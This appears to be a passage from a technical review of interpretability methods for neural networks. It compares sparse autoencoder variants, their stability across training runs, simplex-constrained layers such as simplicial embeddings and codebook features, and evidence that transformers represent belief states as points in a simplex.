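| BatchTopK, k = 24 | 7.36 | 44.53 | 49.52 | 69.40 | 75.60 |
| Sparsemax SAE | 26.11 | 51.71 | 59.23 | 69.49 | 79.95 |

BatchTopK improves in every column, mostly by a little. TopK improves in three but gets worse with one concept and with all of them. Testing two values of k on one dataset cannot show that 24 is the best choice, since 16 or 28 might do better. No term in the training loss targets the right number of concepts, so the average number depends on the scale of the scores at the end of training.

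The retraining is more useful for comparing the methods at similar sparsity. Against BatchTopK with k = 24, the Sparsemax SAE is far ahead with one concept (26.1% to 7.4%), still ahead with ten, and about level with 50, so its advantage with few concepts probably doesn't come from denser codes. The sparsity match is only approximate, because the average of 24 comes from ImageNet and may differ for photographs of food.

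The average of 24 also doesn't show how the count varies between samples: half could use two concepts and the other half 46. The count can vary with other encoders too. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE used one atom for some tokens and more than 80 for others. The average also applies only to CLIP's activations, so it can't substitute for what is missing from the text results.

### What the supplement adds

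The L0 column in the supplement's sparsity table for images is difficult to reconcile with the average of 24. It gives the Sparsemax SAE an L0 of 0.979 and treats higher values as better. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), which uses the same set of measures, defines L0 as the proportion of entries that are zero. On that definition, 2.1% of the 49,152 concepts are active, or about 1,030. TopK's 0.966 would mean about 1,670 active concepts, although k = 32 allows only 32 per token. Counting every concept that is active in any of an image's 197 tokens could explain both numbers, but it would not easily explain BatchTopK's figure, which implies about 9,140 concepts, because 197 tokens with 32 concepts each make at most 6,304.

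In the same table, the Sparsemax SAE has a higher reconstruction error on images than the ReLU SAE, leaving 12.9% of the variance unexplained compared with 9.8%. TopK leaves 16.9% and BatchTopK 27.8%. If the L0 column at least ranks the methods correctly, the ReLU SAE achieves its lower error with more than three times as many active concepts as the Sparsemax SAE.

Wang and colleagues also score how consistently each concept responds to one kind of image. The average is 0.35 for the Sparsemax SAE and 0.16 for the ReLU SAE, the best of the three baselines in that table. Their example images include clear successes, such as separate concepts for a swimming pool, a building and a tree in the same photograph. They also include failures, such as a picture of a child eating for which the three strongest concepts were "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl", and none of them captured the apple in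 the picture.

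## What if the dictionary is constrained and the codes are not?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries, because training starts from random numbers and a different random seed can lead to a different local minimum. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. Only 42% of the atoms in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

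Many of the atoms without a counterpart look meaningful. One atom in the first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the second SAE had no good match for it. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in each still appeared in none of the other eight.

Fel and colleagues' remedy is the Archetypal SAE, which keeps every atom in the convex hull of the activations but leaves the codes free.

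### Comparing two dictionaries

Atoms have no fixed order, so a comparison has to pair them up first. For two dictionaries of K atoms, all of length one, Fel and colleagues define stability as

(d₁·d′_π(1) + … + d_K·d′_π(K))/K

where π is the one-to-one pairing that makes this average as large as possible. Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for atoms that point the same way and 0 for atoms at right angles. If one dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other has (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the best pairing matches the two identical atoms and gives (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. The other pairing would give only 0.4. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

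TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had a stability of 0.54 across four runs that differed only in their seed. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts recurring and half being new, but the average would be the same if every atom had turned by 57 degrees. Paulo and Belrose's results favour the first interpretation, because the similarities in their pairs form two groups, one high and one low. Their 42% is not directly comparable with the 0.54, however, because they count an atom as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both have the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

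The stability of SAEs also depends on how they are trained. Both papers found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Position*. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of 0.80 without any constraint on the atoms. They chose the settings for each type of SAE based on how well its runs agreed, which probably explains part of the difference.

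### Building atoms from activations

The Archetypal SAE takes its dictionary from archetypal analysis:

D = WA

Here A holds the activations, and each row of W lies in the simplex and gives the weights that combine the activations into one atom. Training adjusts W rather than the atoms directly. After each step, it sets negative entries of W to zero and divides each row by its sum. This puts each row back in the simplex, but not always at the point nearest to the updated row, which is the point sparsemax would give.

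W needs one column for every activation. DINOv2 produces over 250 million tokens from the ImageNet photographs, so W would need about 960 billion entries for a dictionary of 3,840 atoms. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a much smaller matrix C, which holds 32,000 cluster centres from k-means and stays fixed during training. This reduces W to about 123 million entries, still about 40 times as many as an ordinary decoder for the same dictionary.

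Cluster centres are averages, so their hull is smaller than the hull of the data. Despite the name, the atoms of an Archetypal SAE need not be extreme points. In the earlier example with activations from 0 to 5, an Archetypal SAE built on the two k-means centres could place atoms only between 1 and 4.

The relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each atom leave the hull by a limited amount:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of Λ is an offset for one atom, learned together with W and limited to a length of at most δ. Fel and colleagues try values of δ from 0.01 to 1 and report that the relaxation brings reconstruction up to the level of an ordinary TopK SAE.

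### What remains of the simplex?

In the unrelaxed version, one can still trace every atom back to a mixture of cluster centres, and no atom is longer than the longest centre. But without constraints on the codes, a coefficient of 0.4 is no longer a 40% share of anything, and reconstructions can lie outside the hull. The codes also depend on the origin again. If every activation moves by the same vector t, the atoms do too, but the reconstruction moves by t times the sum of the code, which is correct only when the code sums to one.

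Free codes do have an advantage when concepts occur independently. An Archetypal SAE needs only three atoms for the earlier box with eight corners, as an ordinary SAE does, because each concept on its own produces an activation at a corner of the box.

Fel and colleagues argue that the hull stabilises the dictionary by excluding directions unrelated to the data. Whether the hull excludes any directions depends on where it lies relative to the origin. For example, if all activations in a plane lie between the directions (4, 1) and (1, 4), no average of them points along (1, 0). The Archetypal SAE then cannot have an atom in that direction, even if it is a concept's true direction.

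Subtracting the mean from the activations first removes this restriction. Centred activations sum to zero, so the opposite of any activation is the sum of all the others, and their cone is the whole space they span. The hull therefore contains points in every direction in that space, though they may have to be close to the origin. A large coefficient can make up for a short atom. The same is true of the cluster centres if they span the space, because their average, weighted by cluster size, is also zero. On centred data, the constraint therefore limits the length of the atoms but not their direction, which is all that stability depends on.

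The paper describes the activations as standardised, which includes centring them. Its geometric explanation therefore cannot account for the stability on its own. A theorem in the appendix doesn't fill the gap either. It bounds the distance between two archetypal dictionaries, but even for identical datasets the bound is

2√K · √(‖a₁‖² + … + ‖a_n‖²)

where a₁ to a_n are all the activations. Any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy this, since no atom can be longer than the longest activation. The theorem gives no reason to expect that two training runs will find the same dictionary.

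### The reported gain in stability

Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries on ImageNet activations from five vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. Their most detailed comparison uses DINOv2 and 2,000 atoms, with 90% of each code's entries equal to zero. That leaves about 200 active atoms per token, more than TopK SAEs usually have.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from data |
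|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The last column is one minus the cosine similarity between each atom and its most similar activation, averaged over the atoms. RA-SAE, which uses TopK codes, explains almost as much variance as the ordinary TopK SAE and is about as stable as the two forms of NMF. Tests on four of the models at five levels of sparsity showed the same general pattern.

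Semi-NMF requires non-negative codes but does not constrain the atoms, and it is practically as stable as RA-SAE. A dictionary can therefore be stable even if its atoms lie outside the convex hull of the data.

### Starting from the same place

In the published code for the Archetypal SAE, W starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts as the corresponding cluster centre. Two runs that use the same C therefore begin training with identical dictionaries and differ only in their encoders and the order of the data. The ordinary SAEs start each run from a different random dictionary.

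Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this head start explains the stability. They tested it by starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres and then letting its atoms move freely. One test used DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits, following the example notebook that Fel and colleagues had published. The other used a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Their results, with distances converted to the stability measure above, are as follows:

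| SAE | DINOv2: stability | DINOv2: variance explained | Pythia: stability | Pythia: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.567 | 57.3% | 0.800 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | 0.757 | 54.2% | 0.830 | 75.8% |
| TopK, started at the centres | 0.932 | 57.0% | 0.888 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start is the most stable in both tests, and it explains more variance than the Archetypal SAE. On Pythia, the Archetypal SAE is barely more stable than a TopK SAE with a random start, and it explains far less variance. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the lower explained variance to the constraint limiting what the dictionary can represent. But they centred the activations, so the hull probably excluded few directions, if any. A more likely cause is that a good dictionary is harder to learn by adjusting W than by moving the atoms.

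They also distinguish between stability, where two runs agree at the end, and *stabilisation*, where runs that start far apart move closer together. To measure stabilisation, they trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on 50 million tokens and tracked the average cosine distance from each atom to the nearest atom in the other run. For TopK SAEs with random starts, the distance fell to about 0.17. For Archetypal SAEs with random starts, it fell from 0.88 to 0.35. With the usual shared start, it stayed near zero throughout, so that comparison could not test whether runs converge.

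The random start may have put the Archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. If a row of W spreads its weight randomly over thousands of centred cluster centres, the centres largely cancel out and the atom starts close to the origin. Starting each run from a different selection of centres would be fairer, but Brzozowski and Chung don't report such a test. They also used one set of hyperparameters, one image class and one layer of one language model. Their results show that the constraint isn't needed for the stability, but don't rule out that it helps in other settings.

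Their second criticism concerns the mean of the activations. If all atoms share a large component, they point in similar directions whatever they represent. Centring reduced the average cosine similarity between different cluster centres from 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia to about zero. Brzozowski and Chung say the public notebook and library do not perform the standardisation that the paper describes.

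This second problem probably had less effect on the published figures than the shared start did. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.89 for RA-SAE's dictionary. Stable rank is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the part that lies along the strongest single direction. For atoms of length one, a stable rank of 5.89 means the average cosine similarity between them is at most 1/5.89, or 0.17. If every atom had a common component of that size, removing it would lower the stability only from 0.927 to about 0.91.

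### Does a stable dictionary contain the right concepts?

A dictionary can be perfectly stable and still contain no information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze the atoms of SAEs at random values and trained only the other parameters. Two runs with the same frozen atoms would have a stability of exactly 1.

Other common measures might not reveal the problem. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs on language models with versions in which the atoms or the encoder were frozen at random values, or the atoms had to stay close to their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. For targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

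Agreement between runs is better evidence when the runs start independently. Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true atoms:

| True atoms | Atoms in the SAE | Similarity to the true atoms | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In both cases the runs resembled the true atoms more than they resembled each other. With 160 atoms for 80 concepts, each run had spare atoms and could use them differently. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on how well an SAE has recovered the true atoms. This bound fails when the runs share a starting point, because that raises their agreement without bringing their atoms closer to the true ones.

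An SAE with low stability can still have found something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Atoms that reappeared in nearly every run carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting the next token. Those that reappeared in almost none had little effect individually and mostly responded to surface features such as punctuation or fragments of words, but together the unstable atoms spanned much the same subspace in every run.

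Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that instability often comes from runs choosing different axes for the same part of activation space. In a plane, for example, one run might use the horizontal and vertical axes and another the two diagonals. Starting both runs from the same cluster centres narrows the search, so they will tend to choose the same axes, but those may not be the axes the network uses.

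Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from atoms that recurred across many independent runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs. This method also produces a stable dictionary, and here the stability is evidence of convergence, but it requires training several SAEs first.

Two training runs of an Archetypal SAE could learn the same atoms and still use different ones for the same activation, because their encoders start from different random values. The Archetypal SAE's stability measure compares only the atoms, so it would not detect this difference. The definition of identifiability in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires independent training runs to produce approximately the same codes as well as the same dictionary.

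### Testing for the right concepts directly

Fel and colleagues have more direct evidence from two other tests. In the first, they compare the atoms with the directions that an image classifier's last layer uses to recognise each class. For every class they take the atom with the highest similarity, and then average over the classes. With dictionaries of about 32,000 atoms, the scores were:

| Model | TopK SAE | Archetypal SAE | RA-SAE, δ = 1 |
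|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| ViT | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

The Archetypal SAE scores higher than TopK at every dictionary size. The relaxed version's score depends more on size, and on ConvNeXt with 512 atoms it is 0.117, below TopK's 0.168. The comparison does not include the original cluster centres. These are averages of similar images and may already point roughly towards their class, so part of the advantage could exist before training.

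The second test uses images with known contents. Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of collages. Each collage shows four different objects, such as gems or birds, from a collection of 9 to 20. They trained each method on the activations, with one atom per kind of object, then looked for the single code entry and threshold that best detected each object.

The Archetypal SAE's average accuracy ranged from 94.8% to 96.3% across the four vision models tested, and RA-SAE's was almost as high. TopK reached 81% to 83%, and the best of the other methods, which included several forms of matrix factorisation, reached about 84%. The gap is larger than it looks because most objects are absent from any given collage. A detector that always output "absent" would be right for 13 of the 17 kinds of object, or 76% of the time. K-means scored 76% to 77%, so it may have done hardly better than such a detector.

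This is the strongest evidence that the Archetypal SAE does more than repeat its starting point, since cluster centres alone do so poorly. The evidence covers only small dictionaries with the correct number of atoms, and nobody knows that number for real activations. The test also did not include an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the same centres. In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, such an SAE was at least as stable as the Archetypal SAE, and it might be as accurate on the collages too.

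## Can the constraint be built into the model itself?

The methods so far describe a network after training. The network computes with the activation x, and researchers later approximate x with the mixture x̂. The alternative is to make the network itself compute with the mixture. Later layers then receive only x̂, so there is no reconstruction error, but the constrained network may perform its task less well than an ordinary one.

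This exactness is only numerical. Even a vertex that the network uses can stand for several unrelated concepts, and someone still has to work out what it means.

### Simplicial embeddings

The clearest example of a built-in simplex layer comes from image recognition. Lavoie, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicial Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning and Downstream Classification*, add one to the end of an image encoder. They use self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels, often by making its outputs agree for two altered copies of the same picture. The layer works as follows:

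1. Turn the encoder's output into L groups of V scores each.
2. Divide the scores by a temperature τ and apply softmax within each group.
3. Join the groups into one long code and pass it to the rest of the network.

The constraint applies to each group of a code separately, and the weights of the next layer are unconstrained. Most of the experiments use 5,000 groups (L) of 13 entries (V), so a code has 65,000 entries that sum to 5,000. Dividing the code by 5,000 would put it in one large simplex, but only in the part where every group has the same total.

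With groups, each independent concept can have its own pair of entries, one for "present" and one for "absent", so ten concepts need only 20 entries. A single simplex with vertices at the data points needed 1,024 vertices for the same ten concepts. A linear layer that reads the grouped code adds up ten weighted averages instead of computing one.

Lowering the softmax temperature τ scales up the scores, which moves weight towards the highest score in each group. The codes are still only approximately sparse, because softmax never returns an exact zero. If τ is too low, the gradients vanish and the encoder stops learning.

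### A constraint that raises accuracy

Lavoie and colleagues tested the codes by training a linear classifier on them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding the layer raised accuracy for all seven self-supervised methods they tried, by 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy for one of these methods, BYOL, rose from 71.9% to 74.1%. The gain was larger when they fine-tuned the network on only 1% of the ImageNet labels (51.6% to 56.7%). Across six other datasets, accuracy fell only on photographs of textures, and the drop was small.

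The length of the code alone doesn't explain the improvement, because accuracy did not improve with the number of groups in a control that used an equally long vector without the softmax. The main drawback is the extra memory needed for the larger layers.

A second comparison shows when the network needs graded weights and when it doesn't. All the figures are for BYOL on CIFAR-100:

| Design | Accuracy |
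|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.7% |
| One entry per group during training (Gumbel method) | 48.6% |
| One code vector per group during training (vector quantisation) | 65.6% |
| Softmax during training, graded weights for the classifier | 73.9% |
| Softmax during training, only the top entry of each group for the classifier | 73.2% |

Forcing the network to pick corners during training hurts performance a lot, but rounding to the corners afterwards loses only 0.7 points. So the finished code is closer to a list of 5,000 choices than to a mixture. With 13 options each, the choices can carry about 18,500 bits, more than a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each, so nobody could read a whole code the way they would read a mixture of three vertices.

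A theorem by Lavoie and colleagues gives an upper limit on the classifier's error, and the softmax makes one term of that limit smaller. They say this proves that the layer improves generalisation, but the training error in the same formula can rise as τ falls, and even a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The measured accuracies are better evidence for the improvement.

Their evidence on interpretability is modest. They kept the classifier's strongest weights for each class and checked which classes relied on the same entries. With the simplex layer, the classes that shared entries were related, such as different flowers or different aquatic mammals. Without it, most classes were linked in one large group. This shows which classes an entry helps to predict, but not what in a picture activates it. The encoder that produces the scores is also still an ordinary network.

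### Codebook features

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) put a bottleneck at every layer of a language model. Each bottleneck has a codebook, a dictionary of typically 10,000 learned vectors. The bottleneck replaces the activation with the sum of the k codebook vectors that have the highest cosine similarity to it.

Suppose the codebook holds (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), and k is 2. The activation (1, 2) is closest in direction to (3, 3) and (0, 4), so the output is their sum, (3, 7). The activation (10, 20) gives the same output, because cosine similarity ignores length.

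Dividing by k turns this sum into an average:

c₁ + … + c_k = (1/k)(k·c₁) + … + (1/k)(k·c_k)

The output is therefore an equal-weight mixture of vertices that are k times as long as the codebook vectors. In the example, it is half of (6, 6) plus half of (0, 8). Codebook features are closely related to the simplex methods but aren't one of them, because each weight can only be 0 or 1/k. With k = 1, the code is a corner of the simplex, as in k-means.

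Tamkin and colleagues point out an advantage of the fixed weights. A vector outside the chosen k contributes nothing, whereas in a code with graded entries, small values can carry information that someone interpreting the code overlooks. But a concept that comes in degrees, such as how positive a review is, has to be spread over several vectors.

### How much performance is lost?

Tamkin and colleagues did not train their language models from scratch. They inserted the codebooks into existing models and fine-tuned the whole network on next-token prediction, with a second loss that keeps the chosen vectors close to the activations. Their largest model has 410 million parameters. These are their results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

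| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on feedforward layers, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Codebooks on feedforward layers, 16 groups with k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.5% |

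With k = 8, the bottleneck reduces performance about as much as replacing the model with one less than half its size. Tamkin and colleagues call the loss modest, which better describes the results with larger k. Splitting the feedforward activations into groups seems to help a lot, but the grouped model also used a higher learning rate for its codebooks, which the researchers say added 4 to 5 points. The bottleneck also made text generation 51% slower in the 410-million-parameter model, even with a fast search for the most similar vectors.

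An ablation compares building the constraint in with adding it afterwards. The figures are next-token accuracies for codebooks on the attention heads, on WikiText-103 and on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories:

| What training adjusts | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Network and codebooks | 57.9% | 46.2% |
| Codebooks only, to predict the next token | 47.1% | 31.2% |
| Codebooks only, to reconstruct activations | 51.7% | 28.4% |

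The last row describes a finished network without changing it, as an SAE does. On WikiText-103 it loses about 18 points more than the version that lets the network adapt. Tamkin and colleagues did not fully tune each variant, but a gap this large suggests that the original activations were not close to sums of eight codebook vectors and that fine-tuning moved them there. As they acknowledge, one is then interpreting a new network. Findings about it may not hold for the original model.

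### Steering with codebook vectors

A built-in code makes causal tests simple, since changing the code changes exactly what later layers receive. Tamkin and colleagues looked for vectors that were active throughout passages on one topic, then switched them on while the model wrote new text. In one version they replaced only the least similar of the eight active vectors in a codebook, which amounts to giving the topic an eighth of the mixture. In the other they replaced all eight with copies of the topic vector, which gives it the whole mixture. The percentages are the share of texts that mentioned the topic:

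| Topic | No change | One vector replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The effect is large, but the test is lenient. A text counted as being about video games if it contained "game", and as being about songs if it contained "song", "music" or "mtv". The scores don't measure whether the text still made sense.

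In a smaller experiment where the concepts were known, a four-layer transformer learned to predict sequences from an artificial system with 100 states. Individual codebook vectors identified the states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. Replacing the vectors for one state with those for another shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. However, these results come from the model that lost the most performance, which had k = 1 and codebooks on all its layers. It produced valid transitions only 64% of the time, compared with 96% with k = 128 and 97% for the unconstrained network.

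### Later bottlenecks drop the fixed weights

The main successor is the ParityTransformer, which Mack, Tou and colleagues trained from scratch with up to 1.3 billion parameters (*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, 2026). Before each feedforward layer, a bottleneck replaces the activation with a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The coefficients vary and can be negative, so this is not a simplex method either.

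The dictionary is never trained. A formula computes each direction from its index number. This saves the memory that a learned dictionary would need at every layer, and guarantees that all directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random atoms scored almost as well as trained ones, which casts doubt on SAEs as descriptions of a network that is already trained. A fixed dictionary is less of a problem here, because the network learns to compute with whatever directions it has.

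Mack and colleagues estimate that their model needs 8 to 14 times as much training as an ordinary transformer to reach a given level of capability. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.81, while the ordinary model reached 2.83 after 3 billion. They report that its features detect concepts at least as well as those of an SAE on an ordinary transformer, and do better in steering and other causal tests. These results are their own, but they include the comparison with SAEs that the codebook experiments lacked.

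Other recent designs constrain the model through named concepts. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds a layer to a trained language model that projects its activations onto a set of concepts and back, so that a user can, for example, reduce the influence of "politics" on a credit decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) places a bottleneck just before the output layer and rebuilds the activation as a sum of contributions from known and unknown concepts. The score of each possible next token is therefore a linear function of the concept activations. If the weights were restricted to the simplex, a token's score could not exceed its highest score at any vertex, but the published design uses a sum, which has no such limit.

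### The case for a simplex at every layer

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Mehta argues that networks should compute on the simplex throughout. In Mehta's view, an unbounded value can be interpreted only relative to other values, whereas a value between 0 and 1 can be compared with two fixed endpoints. In several dimensions, the endpoints should also be separate from one another. A ball is bounded but doesn't meet this requirement, because its surface is one connected piece on which no point is special.

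Shapes with corners solve this, and Mehta compares three. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, too many to interpret. The generalised octahedron has only 2n corners, but nothing keeps an entry at zero once it gets there. The simplex has one corner per entry, and each of its faces is a smaller simplex in which some entries are zero. The entries of a point in the simplex can also be read as probabilities.

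The main challenge in the comments is whether one would have to decide in advance how many behaviours to interpret and train a simplex of that size. Mehta replies that this is roughly right and suggests starting with as many entries as the model has words in its vocabulary. In an appendix to the post, he concedes that the AI company Anthropic's experiments with softmax inside networks might be evidence that the idea won't work in practice, although he thinks they didn't push it far enough.

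There is a more basic difficulty. A corner is easy to locate, but that doesn't give it a single meaning. An entry of a simplex-constrained layer is still a neuron, and it can be as polysemantic as any other. A single sum also makes independent concepts compete, since ten concepts that are all present can have an average weight of at most 0.1. Simplicial embeddings avoid that competition by using many small simplices. (Ordinary transformers already compute convex combinations in their attention heads, but those weights are shares of tokens, not of concepts.)

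Mehta and collaborators tried several ways to keep small networks on the simplex. One was a rescaled ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their sum. For example, it turns the scores 2.0, 0.3, −1.0 and 0.9 into about 0.63, 0.09, 0 and 0.28. Doubling all the scores gives the same result, so the layer discards their overall size. Mehta reported that making this work was not easy and that performance suffered.

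An extension of the project produced a transformer whose internal state always lies on the simplex. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how accurate such a language model is, or whether its vertices are easier to interpret. The design also constrains the state less than it seems to. It takes the logarithm of every entry and subtracts the average, so the state (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) becomes (0.46, −0.23, −0.23). The layers compute updates from these numbers, add them, and convert the result back to a point on the simplex. Any list of numbers that sums to zero corresponds to a point inside the simplex, however large the numbers are, so in these coordinates the model is an ordinary transformer whose activations have a mean of zero. Its state can never reach a vertex, because a vertex has entries of zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

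## Are real activations arranged in simplices?

An ordinary transformer has no layer that confines its activations to a simplex, but training could still arrange them in one. The clearest evidence of this comes from small transformers trained on artificial data, because theory predicts how their activations should be arranged.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The data come from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at every step. Someone who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state and can at best assign a probability to each possible state. This list of probabilities, called a *belief*, is a point in a simplex, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

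*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075.

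A new token x changes the belief η into

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Suppose the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the next token is A. The new belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the update amounts to three steps:

1. Allow for a possible move between states, which gives about (0.773, 0.114, 0.114).
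2. Multiply each entry by the probability that its state emits a B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075), which gives about (0.058, 0.097, 0.009).
3. Divide by the sum, 0.163, to get the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

The beliefs that arise from all possible sequences form a fractal inside the triangle. None reaches a corner. Even after an endless run of As, the probability of the first state is about 0.989, because the process may have just moved to another state.

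The transformer never saw the hidden states. It learned only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues then recorded its 64-dimensional activations on all possible inputs of up to ten tokens and used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that best satisfy

η ≈ Wa + c

where a is the activation and η the correct belief. The predicted beliefs reproduced the fractal closely. The result held when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and the error fell as training went on. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every activation at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal is not an artefact of squeezing 64 dimensions into two.

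This result is encouraging but limited evidence for simplex-constrained dictionaries. The regression finds the two dimensions that best match the beliefs and ignores the other 62, whereas a dictionary has to reconstruct all 64. If the activations also vary in other ways, for instance with a token's position in the sequence, three vertices will reconstruct them poorly even though those two dimensions contain a triangle.

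The simplex may also be spread across layers, in which case a dictionary trained on one layer would miss it. In a second process, two random bits are followed by a third that indicates whether they differ. The process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs about which state it is in, and some of these beliefs predict the same next token but different later ones. No single layer represented the beliefs well, but the activations of all layers joined together did. Distances between the joined activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

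These processes have three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions, and a process as rich as natural language would need more states than a transformer has dimensions, so Shai and colleagues expect large models to represent beliefs only in compressed form. They did not test whether the network uses the beliefs it represents. A transformer doesn't always need to represent beliefs linearly, since one built by hand solves the two-bit task perfectly without doing so.

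### Beliefs that fill other shapes

Some processes would need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary hidden Markov model, but a few real numbers can describe them if one borrows the mathematics of quantum theory. A belief is then still a point in a convex set, but the set need not be a simplex. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, on such processes. For one of them the beliefs lie in a disc, and a linear map from the activations recovered them. For another the set had a shape that even quantum theory doesn't allow. Networks with random weights gave much larger errors, so training produced these shapes. (The networks themselves are ordinary software, with nothing physically quantum about them.)

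A disc is a problem for any dictionary with a finite number of vertices, because every point on its edge is a corner in the relevant sense: none is an average of other points in the disc. K vertices spaced evenly around the edge leave gaps of up to

1 − cos(π/K)

times the radius. The gap is half the radius for three vertices, 13% for six and 3% for twelve. Free vertices can enclose the whole disc, but only from outside it, where there are no beliefs.

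A hexagon can approximate a round set of beliefs, so a good fit with six vertices doesn't mean that the network distinguishes six states.

### Searching a language model for simplices

With ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states, so there are no correct beliefs to use in a regression. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Matthew Levinson (April 2026), searches for simplices without them. The model is Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and the search uses an existing JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 atoms for its layer 20:

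1. Sort the SAE's atoms into 512 or 768 groups, so that the atoms of each group lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.
2. For each promising group, compute its share of the reconstruction on every token where at least one of its atoms is active.
3. Fit AAnets (the neural version of archetypal analysis) with two to seven vertices to these partial reconstructions, and look for an elbow in the error.
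4. Keep the groups that fit a simplex with three or more vertices best. Two vertices would only make a line, which an ordinary direction already describes.

The simplex constraint applies to AAnet's weights. The SAE underneath is an ordinary one, with free atoms and free non-negative codes.

Thirteen groups passed the selection, eleven with three vertices and two with four. For comparison, Levinson also divided the atoms into random groups and applied the same selection, and three of those groups passed.

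The main test asks whether the weights contain something that no single atom does. For each group, Levinson chose the 50 next tokens whose predicted probabilities varied most. A linear model then predicted each token's log-probability from the weights, and competing models predicted it from one atom at a time. The weights "win" a token if they beat the best atom. Levinson ran the test separately on inputs near the vertices and on inputs in the interior of the simplex. Five groups passed at least one of the two versions:

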